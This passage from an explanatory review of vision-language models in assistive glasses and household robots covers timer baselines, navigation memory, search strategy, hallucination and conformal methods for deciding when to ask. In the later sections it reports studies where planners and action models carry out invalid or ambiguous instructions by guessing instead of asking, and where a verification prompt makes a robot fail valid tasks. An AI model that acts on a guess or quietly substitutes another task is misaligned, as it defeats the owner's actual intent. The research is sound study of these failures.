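Chen chose the two delays using the test recordings, which favours the timer. With delays chosen on other recordings, the timer still scored 0.361.

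The 15-second tolerance explains much of this. An alarm 25 seconds into a step counts as correct for any mistake between 10 and 40 seconds into the step. Suppose 50 of 100 steps contain a mistake, and half of those mistakes fall in that window. The timer, which uses no information about the cooking, raises 100 alarms, of which 25 are correct. Its precision is 0.25, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 0.33.

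At a single check, elapsed time is almost worthless for telling whether a step is finished or has gone wrong. But the timer only has to trigger a message once, at a reasonable moment, rather than be right at every check. In Qualcomm Interactive Cooking, annotators also placed 91% of the comments on mistakes exactly at the end of a step, and a program can learn from the training data how long each step usually takes.

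One timer with a completion accuracy of zero isn't a fair opponent for a model that does both jobs. Chen therefore tested many rules that use only the elapsed time, the position of the step in the recipe, the wording of the instruction and statistics from the training data. Some raise more alarms and others confirm more steps. The best combinations of completion accuracy and mistake F1 form a curve that Chen calls the video-blind frontier. A model's margin is

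Δ = F1(model) − F1(frontier)

where the second term is the best mistake F1 that a blind rule can reach with the same completion accuracy or a higher one. If Δ is negative, some rule that never sees a frame does at least as well on completion and better on mistakes.

On Ego-MC-Bench, the published model with the highest mistake F1 scored 0.27, with a completion accuracy of 33.0%. The frontier at that accuracy is about 0.324, so the model fell short by 0.054 (Δ = −0.054). None of the 18 published results that Chen compared passed the frontier. Chen also ran 12 general models without extra training. None of them passed it on Qualcomm Interactive Cooking, but the strongest, Qwen3.8-Max, passed it by 0.025 on Ego-MC-Bench. On a third benchmark, GuideMe, which covers other kinds of task, a system that never spoke would have matched or beaten 11 of 13 published results on timing.

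A model could use the images and still score worse than a timer because it raises too many false alarms, so these comparisons don't prove that the models ignore the video. But such a score isn't evidence that the images helped.

### Training with the clock held constant

Chen's remedy is evidence-contrastive training, which pairs examples so that the model can't infer the answer from elapsed time. For example, someone might finish chopping an onion 20 seconds into the step. The training program then finds another step in the same recording that is far from finished at 20 seconds, such as frying the onion. The correct answer to "is the step complete?" is yes for the first and no for the second. Because the kitchen, the cook and the elapsed time are the same in both, the model has to use the food, the hands and the instruction. Chen uses the same method to pair mistakes with steps that are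 going well.

The training used 209 cooking videos and took about 15 hours on one data-centre chip. The model was Qwen3-VL-2B, which is small by current standards. The table compares it with the timer and with the same training without the pairs. The figures for training are averages over two runs without the pairs and four runs with them:

| | Qualcomm: steps confirmed in time | Qualcomm: mistake F1 | Ego-MC-Bench: steps confirmed in time | Ego-MC-Bench: mistake F1 |
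|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 0% | 0.316 | 0% | 0.373 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, untrained | 10.5% | 0.146 | 14.4% | 0.215 |
| Trained without pairs | 26.5% | 0.256 | 48.3% | 0.337 |
| Trained with pairs | 40.8% | 0.247 | 59.0% | 0.246 |

All four runs with pairs were beyond the frontier on both tests, although the model had never trained on Ego-MC-Bench. A published version of the same model, trained on about 25,000 artificial examples as well as real recordings, confirmed 30.4% of the steps on Ego-MC-Bench. The pairs did not improve mistake F1 on either test, and they lowered it on Ego-MC-Bench. The timer still has the highest mistake F1 in both columns.

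Two further tests give better evidence that the trained model uses the video. Chen collected 931 pairs of checks from the test recordings, again with equal elapsed time and opposite answers, and recorded how often the model gave a higher probability of "yes" to the check whose correct answer was "yes". A rule using only elapsed time would score 50%. On questions about completion, a rule that also used the usual length of each step would score 65%, and the model scored 90% to 92%. On questions about mistakes, the model scored 75% to 77%.

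In the other test, Chen replaced each video with a different one, from the same recipe where possible, and kept the instructions and timing the same. Completion accuracy fell from 41.2% to 13.4% in the run tested. The model mostly waited longer before confirming a step, which is what an assistant should do when the video doesn't show the step being finished.

### Why a few false alarms spoil so much

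The pairs helped mainly by reducing false alarms. During steps without a mistake, the model trained without them raised a false alarm at 18.3% of its checks, and the one trained with them at 7.3%. Both rates may sound tolerable, but a 30-second step has six checks. If each check has a chance p of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

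For six checks this gives

1 − 0.82⁶ ≈ 0.70

1 − 0.93⁶ ≈ 0.35

so an 18% rate would spoil 70% of the steps and a 7% rate 35%. The measured shares were lower, 40.8% and 26.5%. The checks aren't really independent, because a model that misreads a scene once will often misread it again five seconds later, and several false alarms in one step spoil it only once. Steps also vary in length.

A false alarm does more harm to someone wearing the glasses than one lost step does in a benchmark. Chen cites earlier research showing that people become less likely to act on an alert after false or repeated ones. A wearer who has heard three pointless warnings about a mug may ignore one about a hot pan.

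The model trained with pairs often stays quiet when it should speak, and it caught only 18% of the mistakes on Ego-MC-Bench. It also depends on being told when each step begins. In a version of the Qualcomm test without that information, completion accuracy was between 16% and 22%.

An alarm can count as correct even if it names the wrong mistake, because the tests score only its timing. For example, a model could get credit for telling a cook who had forgotten the salt to turn down the heat. Chen read 25 of the alarms that had counted as correct and found that nine named the actual mistake, three named part of it, and 13 named a different one.

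## Following instructions about things out of view

When the robot finds the kettle but no mug beside it, the current camera frame can't show where the mug is. The robot needs a record of where it has been, what it saw there and when, and how much of the instruction it has carried out. Without the times, it couldn't tell which of two sightings of the mug was more recent.

The robot should also record what it learns from its own attempts. In *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) inspected 100 failed runs by two VLMs in simulated homes. They attributed 35 to forgotten visual details and 18 to overlooked changes in the surroundings. In another 31, the model had not recorded something an action revealed, such as that a drawer was locked. A locked drawer looks the same as an unlocked one, so a robot that forgets its failed attempt will probably try again.

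### Directions through a building

Much of the evidence on this kind of memory comes from vision-and-language navigation, in which an agent follows written directions through a building it has never seen. Peter Anderson and colleagues introduced the best-known test, Room-to-Room (R2R), in 2018. Its instructions are in the style of "leave the bedroom, go past the sofa and stop by the kettle". In the original version, the agent jumps between fixed viewpoints in scanned buildings, so it can't collide with furniture. In a later version, R2R-CE, the agent moves and turns in small steps. RxR-CE works the same way but has longer and more complex instructions.

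The survey *From Instruction Following to Cognitive Navigation* (2026) lists the usual measures. Success rate is the share of runs in which the agent stops close enough to the goal, typically within three metres. Success weighted by path length (SPL) also penalises detours:

SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

N is the number of runs, and Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeds and 0 if it fails. lᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. Suppose the kettle is 10 metres away in each of three runs. The robot walks straight to it in the first, reaches it after 20 metres in the second because it tries the wrong room first, and stops in the wrong room in the third. The runs score 1, 0.5 and 0, so the success rate is 67% and the SPL is 50%. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful runs, here 0.75.

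Neither measure fits the mug instruction perfectly. A robot can stop within three metres of the kettle and still be on the wrong side of the counter. SPL also compares the robot with one that already knows the way, so even a sensible search lowers the score.

The table gives results for buildings outside the training data. *Grounding VLN* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a small VLM for the task, while *SpaceVLN* (Deng, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used general VLMs without navigation training. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra with notes and code it had prepared from the training routes.

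| System | R2R-CE success | R2R-CE SPL | RxR-CE success | RxR-CE SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceVLN | 53.3% | 34.5% | 48.9% | 31.7% |
| GroundingVLN | 69.9% | 64.1% | 75.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, usual step limit | 80.0% | – | 82.0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, up to ten times as many steps | 88.0% | – | 90.0% | – |

GPT-6 Astra's scores are all whole percentages, so they may come from a sample of about 100 routes, whereas Deng and colleagues ran all 1,839 routes in their R2R-CE test. But the result is credible, because a separate evaluation of GPT-6 Astra reported 81.3% on R2R-CE. On the original R2R, *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) reports that a specialised system reached 74% in unseen test buildings.

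### Choosing a point on the floor

GroundingVLN first splits the instruction into ordered subtasks. At each decision, its VLM writes what it has done, what is in view and what remains, and attaches image coordinates to the landmarks it mentions. It then chooses to move, turn or stop. To move, it picks a pixel on the floor. Other software uses the depth reading to convert that pixel into a position in the room, then plans a path around the furniture. The VLM therefore runs only about nine times per route.

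The pixel goal also has to match the robot's progress through the instruction. Suppose the robot must go to the kettle and then the dishwasher, and can see both from the door. If it headed for the farthest visible point of the route, it might skip the kettle. Li and colleagues trained their model to choose the farthest visible point within the current subtask, so it should stop at the kettle first.

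They also tested which parts of the design matter. Without coordinates for the landmarks, the success rate on R2R-CE fell from 69.9% to 66.1%. It fell to 62.2% when the training data no longer tracked the same landmark from one view to the next. Leaving out the final stage of reinforcement learning caused the largest drop, to 57.2%. That stage rewarded correct decisions and pixel goals that were reachable and kept the robot on the route. Splitting the instruction into subtasks added only 1.8 points.

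On a real wheeled robot, GroundingVLN did better than three other systems at every level of difficulty, though the test included only ten runs per level. It also depends on a depth camera, and adding realistic errors to the simulated depth readings reduced success to 65.5%.

### Past frames and written notes

The simplest memory is a collection of past frames, to which the agent adds each new one. Nothing marks an old frame as out of date. If someone moves a mug off the counter, the frame showing it there stays in memory, and the model has to detect that a later frame contradicts it.

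Liang and colleagues tested whether adding past images helps. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, completed 36.6% of 800 tasks when given the current image and a full text record of earlier events. When they added as many past images as would fit, success fell to 26.2%, and the time per step rose from 4.1 to 39.1 seconds. A stronger model might use the images better, but in Shen and colleagues' tests on live video, older clips also lowered accuracy about the present.

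Written notes take far fewer tokens. *Scaffolding Foundation Models into Physical-World Agents Pushes the Frontier of Long-Horizon Navigation* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called NavMCP that updates its notes after every stretch of walking. The notes list what the robot saw, which areas it has searched, what is uncertain and what it still has to find. Entries refer to saved frames, so the model can check the notes against the images.

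Notes also record where something was absent, which a robot needs to know to avoid searching the same room twice. But a note such as "no mug on the counter" becomes false as soon as someone puts one there, and the robot can't tell this from the wording. A timestamp on each note at least lets the robot trust a ten-second-old note more than one from yesterday.

### Maps with language features

VLMaps, a 2023 system, divides a floor plan into small cells and stores what the robot saw in each cell as an image vector. The program can compare these vectors with words, as with CLIP, so it finds a kettle by looking for the cells that best match "kettle". Nobody has to decide in advance which objects the map should include.

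New views update the cells they cover, and VLMaps averages the vectors from different views. Averaging reduces noise but makes the map slow to register a change. If nine views of a cell showed the mug and the tenth shows an empty counter, nine-tenths of the average still comes from views with the mug. If the robot never sees the counter again, the cell doesn't change.

DynaMem handles this by deleting old entries. When its depth camera detects empty space where the map has an object, DynaMem removes that part of the map, up to a distance of two metres. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that in changing surroundings DynaMem succeeded in 70% of attempts to pick up an object and drop it elsewhere, compared with 30% for OK-Robot, which uses a fixed map. But if someone moves a mug, DynaMem's map still shows it in its old place until the robot looks there again.

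### Scene graphs

ConceptGraphs builds a scene graph from camera and depth images without a fixed list of categories. To update the graph, the software has to match each object in a new view with an existing node. If it doesn't recognise a moved mug as the same one, the graph will contain two mugs. Links between objects can also become outdated. If someone moves the kettle, the mug's recorded position is still correct, but its link "next to the kettle" is not. A robot asked for the mug next to the kettle could then fetch the wrong one.

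SayPlan, another 2023 system, arranges its graph in levels, such as floors, rooms and objects. The language model opens only the parts that seem relevant instead of reading a list of everything in the building. Ordinary path-planning software works out the route. SayPlan starts from a finished graph, which may be out of date by the time the robot gets its instruction.

*LookPlanGraph* (2025) therefore treats every object in such a graph as unconfirmed until the robot sees it. The system in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) records how recent each position is and adds an action's result only after a check confirms it, so a missed grasp should not leave the graph showing the mug in the dishwasher.

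SpaceVLN builds its graph during the run, so it doesn't rely on an old map. At each planning stage, the robot takes 12 pictures in a circle and adds a waypoint to the graph with its position, floor, room type and nearby landmarks. Links connect waypoints the robot can move between, and a separate list records the order in which it visited them. A second, short-term memory holds the position of the landmark the robot is heading for, such as the kitchen door, and resets when the robot gets a new subtask.

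Removing the waypoint graph reduced success on R2R-CE from 53.3% to 38.9%, and removing both memories reduced it to 37.3%. Deng and colleagues show that a general VLM benefits greatly from a record of the layout. Even with that record, the VLM takes long detours. Dividing SPL by success gives an average efficiency of 0.65 for SpaceVLN's successful runs, compared with 0.92 for GroundingVLN's.

SpaceVLN succeeded in 24 of 50 runs with a real robot, where success meant stopping within two metres of the target. The best of the four other systems succeeded in 17. SpaceVLN did best in an open hall, where it succeeded in 10 of 18 runs. On routes between the hall and an office, it succeeded in 6 of 14.

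### When the mug has moved

A robot can act on outdated information about an object even after seeing the object change. In one part of EmbodiedMemory-Bench, the model receives a history in which an object changes place or state, followed by unrelated activity in other rooms, and then has to do something with the object. Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.9%, the best of any model without a separate memory system. GPT-5.4 scored 46.7% and GPT-5.4-mini 25.8%. These aren't the newest models, but the task only requires them to use the latest information about the object in a record they already have.

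Liang and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4-mini a memory that replaces an object's old location with the new one and keeps actions and their results in a separate list. The model's score rose to 58.1%. TeleMem, an existing memory system, raised it further, to 72.0%. But a household robot also needs to remember failed actions, such as trying a locked drawer. In tasks that depend on this, TeleMem lowered the score from 19.0% to 4.2%, while Liang and colleagues' memory raised it to 44.1%.

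If someone moves a mug while the robot is in another room, even a perfect record of what the robot saw will be out of date. *OmniNav* (2026) simulates this by moving the last of several targets during the run. A version that can't update its memory goes to the old location and fails. The full system deletes the old entry when it detects the change and starts searching again.

### Choosing where to search

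The robot should consider both how likely the mug is to be in a place and how long it would take to check. If the mug is in exactly one of several places and the robot always recognises it, the expected search time is lowest when the robot checks places in descending order of

pᵢ / cᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the mug is in place i and cᵢ is the time needed to go there and look. For example:

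| Place | Probability | Time to check | Probability per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.2 | 5 s | 0.040 |
| Cupboard | 0.5 | 20 s | 0.025 |
| Living room | 0.3 | 60 s | 0.005 |

Starting with the sink, then the cupboard and then the living room, the expected time is

5 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 39 seconds

because the robot goes to the cupboard only if the sink is empty, and to the living room only if both are. Searching the most likely place first and the least likely last would take 20 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 5 = 51 seconds on average. The rule is exact only if the times don't depend on the order. In a real home they do, so the robot should recalculate them after each move or compare whole routes.

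*HitMem* (2026) estimates where a moved object is likely to be based on where other people or robots have gone and which places suit that kind of object. If someone walked from the kettle to the sofa, the living room becomes a much better guess. The times can come from a map.

An unsuccessful look should lower a place's probability, but not always to zero. Suppose the mug has a 50% chance of being in the cupboard, and the robot would spot it there four times out of five. After it looks and sees no mug, the chance is still

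0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

so the cupboard may deserve a second look before the robot goes upstairs, or gives up and asks. NavMCP has a similar safeguard, an instruction not to treat absence from a single view as proof that something isn't there.

### Longer searches

In NavMCP, a general VLM selects what to look for and where, and a navigation model moves the robot there. Lei and colleagues tested it mainly on questions that require exploring a simulated home. In one run, the robot had to find a small black sofa. It ruled out five rooms, noting each one, before finding it in the corner of a bedroom.

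NavMCP correctly answered 74.0% of the questions in one test. With the same two models, accuracy fell to 69.4% without the running notes. It fell to 68.1% when the VLM received only the last view from each walk, because the robot may pass the object on the way and end up where it can't be seen. When the VLM could only send an instruction and get back the result and the final view, with no notes carried over, accuracy fell to 59.1%.

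The benefit was greatest on long routes. Lei and colleagues used a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot for 20 runs at each distance:

| System | One room | Several rooms | Over 20 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation model, without long-term planning or notes | 80% | 35% | 0% |
| Planning and notes, with a simple exploration rule | 70% | 60% | 15% |
| NavMCP | 90% | 85% | 60% |

In a single room, NavMCP succeeded in only two more runs than the next best system, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the longest routes it succeeded 12 times, compared with 3 for the next best, which is strong evidence that a robot needs both good planning and good navigation over long distances.

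GPT-6 Astra also has much more trouble with long tasks. On LHPR-VLN, a simulated test with many stages, it succeeded in 21.1% of runs, and in 28.9% when allowed up to ten times as many steps. The best published result had been 5.3%. The model sometimes got stuck on the way to an intermediate goal, lost track of its plan and wandered. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports 9 successes in 23 navigation and search trials on a real wheeled robot.

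### Nearby objects and whole layouts

Part of the difficulty may be that VLMs handle the space around a few objects better than the layout of a whole home. Deng and colleagues cite *OpenEQA* (2024), which found weaknesses in answering questions about physical surroundings, and *Thinking in Space*, which found that VLMs had some awareness of local space but were poor at reasoning about the whole.

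*Thinking in Space* introduced VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about videos of indoor spaces. The model scores below come from *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) and the human scores from *Cog3DMap* (2026):

| Type of question | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an object | 43.8 | 68.0 | 71.3 | 60.4 |
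| Distance in metres | 5.3 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 47.0 |
| Direction of one object from another | 41.3 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 95.8 |
| Planning a route | 31.5 | 33.0 | 46.8 | 95.8 |
| Average of all eight types | 34.0 | 49.1 | 52.7 | 79.2 |

The newer models had overtaken people at judging an object's size, which a model can often do from a single view. They had barely improved at questions about direction, and people were still about twice as accurate at planning routes. The direction and route tasks were multiple choice, so some of the models' correct answers were probably guesses.

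A specialised model in *SSR* (2026) reached an average of 73.9, close to the human score. It did better than people at estimating sizes and distances, so it must trail them on some other questions by more than the average suggests. Models can also score well by relying on what is typical, such as the usual width of a desk. The smaller model in *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) scored 62.7 on VSI-Bench but 56.4 on a version designed to prevent this.

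Poor vision doesn't explain the whole problem. In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026), models received written descriptions of a space instead of images. The best model scored 8.34% at reconstructing the overall layout, compared with 26.44% for people.

These scores are for models older than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 80% on R2R-CE. That suggests newer models have become much better at using spatial information on short routes, but Astra's results on LHPR-VLN don't settle whether they can keep track of a whole building.

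## Deciding whether to act, look again or ask

A robot that finds the kettle but no mug beside it can search, ask its owner or report that there is no mug. The best choice depends on the reason for the doubt:

| Reason for doubt | Example | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| The image is poor, or something blocks part of it | The kettle covers most of the mug | A new viewpoint |
| The object is out of sight | The mug is in a cupboard | A search |
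| Several objects fit the words | Two mugs stand by the kettle | A question |
| The instruction is false of the scene | There is no mug in the kitchen | A refusal that gives the reason |

If a robot sees two mugs and doesn't know which one the speaker meant, looking from a new viewpoint won't tell it. But asking wastes the owner's time when the robot could find the answer by stepping to the left. If the robot sees no mug on the counter, the mug may be hidden or the instruction may be wrong, and the robot has to search to find out which. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people misremembered an object's location about once in seven attempts.

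### When something blocks the view

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Occ*, measured how much a blocked view affects a robot's performance. In 2,000 variations of simulated tabletop tasks, they placed an extra object between the camera and something the robot needed. They kept a variation only if replaying a successful run still completed the task, so the arm could do every task if the policy directed it to the right place.

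With a single camera, five vision-language-action models (VLAs) succeeded in 88% to 96% of ordinary tasks but only 41% to 57% of tasks where the view was blocked. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 90% to 41%. Adding a wrist camera raised success by 2.2 to 8.3 points in ordinary scenes and by 22.1 to 45.5 points in blocked ones, so the missing view explains much of the failure.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to generate the wrist camera's view from the main image before choosing its movements. It succeeded in 65% of the blocked tasks, and in 74% when it received the real wrist view instead. The generated view is an educated guess, so it can't show whether a blue mug or a white one is behind the kettle if both are equally likely.

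A robot without a second camera has to move the one it has. Suppose the mug is directly behind the kettle. To see the mug's centre, the camera must move sideways by more than

w · D / g

where w is half the kettle's width, D is the distance from the camera to the mug and g is the gap between kettle and mug. With w = 0.1, D = 1.3 and g = 0.3 metres, that is 0.43 metres. Turning the camera on the spot wouldn't help, and a pair of glasses would have to ask the wearer to step aside.

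### Expecting what is usually there

A model can also be wrong about a clear picture. In object hallucination, it reports an object that the image doesn't contain. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit attribute this to the model relying too much on what it has learned to expect from text, and note that the image influences the answer less as the answer gets longer. A model describing a kettle and a box of tea bags might add a mug because the three often appear together. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit also cite research that found no causal link between training models to locate objects and fewer hallucinations.

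In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of expectations by removing one essential part of an object, such as the spout of a kettle, from each of 452 photographs. They asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. The models correctly answered "not visible" for 40% to 70% of the edited photographs, while people did so for 98%. The models were right about at least 94% of the originals, so they could recognise the parts. When they were wrong about the edited photographs, all nine chose "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see".

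A simple calculation shows how an expectation can outweigh evidence. Suppose 99 in 100 mugs have a handle, and the image is 20 times as likely if this mug has none. The odds that the handle is missing are

(1 / 99) × 20 ≈ 0.2

which is a probability of only 17%. A model that reasoned this way would be right about most mugs and wrong about many broken ones. But people's 98% shows that the photographs contained much stronger evidence than this, and the models failed to use it.

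Luo and colleagues then told the models that an object detector hadn't found the part. This warning helped every model, and it helped more when given after the first answer than before the question, but 44% to 85% of the original errors remained. A planner may therefore make the same error despite a correct warning from its own detector. The test concerns missing parts, so it doesn't show how often a model would report a whole mug that isn't there.

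### Easy questions and consistent answers

An agent that makes hundreds of small visual judgements a day needs to get nearly all of them right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models' reliability with 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% on a stricter score, which requires a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

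Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. With six correct answers this is 15/15 and with five it is 5/15, so one slip lowers the score for that question from 100% to 33%.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is 86% because the errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Running a model repeatedly and comparing its answers would catch unstable judgements but could miss these consistent errors.

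Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). More reasoning did little to fix them. Raising the effort setting of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high improved its strict score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3.1 points on visual tasks. A robot that is unsure about a mug would therefore probably benefit more from taking a better picture than from reasoning longer about the one it has.

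The models' expressions of doubt are hard to interpret. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%, but Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) cites a study in which VLMs were consistently overconfident when counting.

Every question in the exam was answered incorrectly by at least one model while the exam was being built, so errors should be rarer in an ordinary kitchen. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, so an owner's answer can be wrong too.

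### Missing or only hidden

Su and colleagues tested whether simulated robots could determine that an object was absent. Half of the instructions named an object that was in a particular room, and the other half named a plausible object that wasn't in the room specified. The robot had to go to the room, search it, and either identify the object or report that it couldn't find it.

An older navigation model with an added "not found" option reached the right room and made the right decision in 34% of runs. A system that used trained navigation to reach the room and GPT-4o to search it managed 41%. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still have to decide when they had searched enough. To discourage both hasty and endless searches, Su and colleagues multiply the score of a correct run by the share of the room's objects that came into view and by

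min(p / ℓ, ℓ / p)

where p is the length of the robot's search and ℓ is the length of a reference search. If ℓ is 6 metres, stopping after 3 metres halves the score, and so does wandering for 12.

A version of the system with GPT-3.5 sometimes reported an object missing when it was there. In 56% of the examined runs where this happened, the robot hadn't reached the right room. A robot should therefore check that it is in the kitchen before it reports that the kitchen has no mug.

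Searching the same place again helps only if the second look can reveal something new. In the earlier cupboard example, one unsuccessful look lowered the chance that the mug was there from 50% to 17%. A second would lower it to about 4%, but only if the two looks' errors were independent. They wouldn't be if a bag of flour hid the mug the first time and the second look was from the same spot.

### Guessing and carrying on regardless

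Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave six VLM planners photographs with 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given. The planners held back 41.3% of the time when the object wasn't in the picture, but only 2.6% of the time when several objects fit the description. In those cases they usually picked one, although a short question would have resolved the doubt. The best planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back in 39% of all cases. The six planners are no longer the newest models, but more reasoning may not help, since it made GPT-5.4 models hold back less often.

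On a sample of 1,000 instructions, adding a rule about when to decline, along with examples, raised the rate at which Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 correctly held back from 18% to 94%. This doesn't show that the problem is solved, because every instruction in the test called for holding back, and a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. Yeke and colleagues also counted it as a failure when a planner proposed to search for a missing object and assumed the search would succeed. For a mug in a cupboard, searching is the right first step, as long as the robot reports back if it doesn't find the mug.

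Most VLAs can't ask questions because they output only movements. For *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight of them 1,413 false, contradictory or impossible instructions, each adapted from a valid task in the same scene. π0.5 completed the original task in 94.5% of runs with a valid instruction and in 77.2% of runs with an invalid one. If someone asked for a teapot that wasn't there, a policy like this might well pick up the mug it usually picks up.

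OpenVLA, an older open model, completed the original task in only 22.5% of the invalid runs. This is weak evidence of caution, because when it failed at a task it could normally do, its gripper still moved on average 69% as far towards the original target as in the valid run. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that similarly grasped at empty air where a bottle of salad dressing usually stood.

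A prompt to check the instruction first did not reliably help. With it, π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 points less often under invalid instructions, but its success on valid instructions fell by 38.8 points. Hou and colleagues also cite 2025 research that trained a VLA to detect a false premise and offer a correction before moving.

### KnowNo and the set of plausible actions

A useful robot has to ask when it is in doubt and act when it isn't, so it needs a threshold for deciding which to do. KnowNo, the system Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) present in *Robots That Ask For Help*, sets this threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to limit how often the right option gets left out.

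A language model first receives the instruction and a text description of the scene. It writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the program records the probability of each. Comparing letters is fairer than comparing whole sentences, because a sentence's probability tends to fall with its length.

These probabilities can't be taken at face value, since a model may be right far less often than they suggest. KnowNo corrects for this with calibration examples, situations in which a person has marked the right option. For each example i, it calculates

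κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where f is the probability that the model gave to the right option yᵢ in situation xᵢ. A high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely. With N examples and an allowed error rate ε, the program sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets round up. If that score is q, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

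With 99 examples and an allowed error of 10%, the position is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.72, options with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 stay in the set. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.48 to picking up the blue mug and 0.41 to picking up the white one. Both stay, so the robot asks which one its owner meant. If the probabilities were 0.80 and 0.12, only the blue mug would stay, and the robot would pick it up without asking.

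The method works because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right option has a probability of at least 0.28 and stays in the set. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo uses the right option's lowest probability across all steps, so that the guarantee covers the whole run.

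The argument doesn't require an accurate model. A poor model gets higher scores on the examples, which lowers the threshold and leads to more questions. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E. The system using it still met their 85% target by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with PaLM-2L, the model they mainly used.

With PaLM-2L, a real robot in an office kitchen chose a correct plan in 87% of trials when it could ask for help, compared with 62% when it never asked. It completed the task in 76% of trials, below the 85% target, because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the arm can carry it out. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a household robot might need to ask less often.

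### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee also assumes that the scene description is correct and that the person answers truthfully. If a detector lists a mug that doesn't exist, KnowNo treats it as real. KnowNo can therefore resolve doubt about what the speaker meant, but it doesn't protect against object hallucination.

The assumption most likely to fail is that new situations resemble the calibration examples. Suppose the examples come from a home with a few distinctive mugs, and the robot moves to a café with shelves of similar ones. The right option's probability may now fall below 0.28 in 30% of cases instead of 10%, and the robot would exclude that option each time without any sign that something had changed. The argument about ranks fails because the new score is no longer equally likely to take each of the 100 places. Replacing the language model can have the same effect.

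New examples from the café would restore the guarantee. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label a calibration set for single-step tasks, and about four hours to label 400 multi-step examples.

Even in a familiar setting, the 90% is an average over situations. If 80% of instructions are easy and the right option stays in the set for 98% of those, it could stay for only 58% of the hard ones:

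0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of examples. For any one set of 99, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter threshold to allow for this.

### Looking until one answer remains

KnowNo asks a person when several options remain. *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses the same statistical method to make a robot keep looking instead. The robot receives a multiple-choice question, such as whether the dishwasher in the kitchen is open, and explores until only one answer remains.

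For each view, a VLM gives a probability f_y for every answer y. It also gives a relevance R, the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether it can answer the question from this view. The program combines them as

ρ_y = R · (f_y − 1)

and rules out an answer if ρ_y falls below a threshold that comes from calibration. Suppose the threshold is −0.5. In the living room, R might be 0.05. Even if the VLM guesses "open" at 0.7 and "closed" at 0.3, the scores are −0.015 and −0.035, and both answers stay. In front of the dishwasher, R might be 0.9, with "open" at 0.9 and "closed" at 0.1. The scores are then −0.09 and −0.81, so the robot rules out "closed" and stops.

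To choose where to look next, the program marks up to three points on the visible floor with letters and has the VLM rate them. It adds the ratings to a map, which steers the robot towards unexplored areas that seem relevant. In simulated homes, the robot found answers in fewer steps with the ratings than without them.

Even with the maximum number of steps, the robot was right only about 60% of the time, mostly because the VLM misread views that showed the relevant object. The guarantee is only that the right answer usually stays in the set. If several answers remain when time runs out, the robot has to guess. Current VLMs are much better at such questions, but Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that some errors would remain even after repeated looks.

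Su and colleagues' newer search system uses a simpler rule, reporting success when a detector's confidence passes a fixed threshold. They acknowledge that this rule may work less well in environments unlike those the detector was trained on.

### When a question is worth asking

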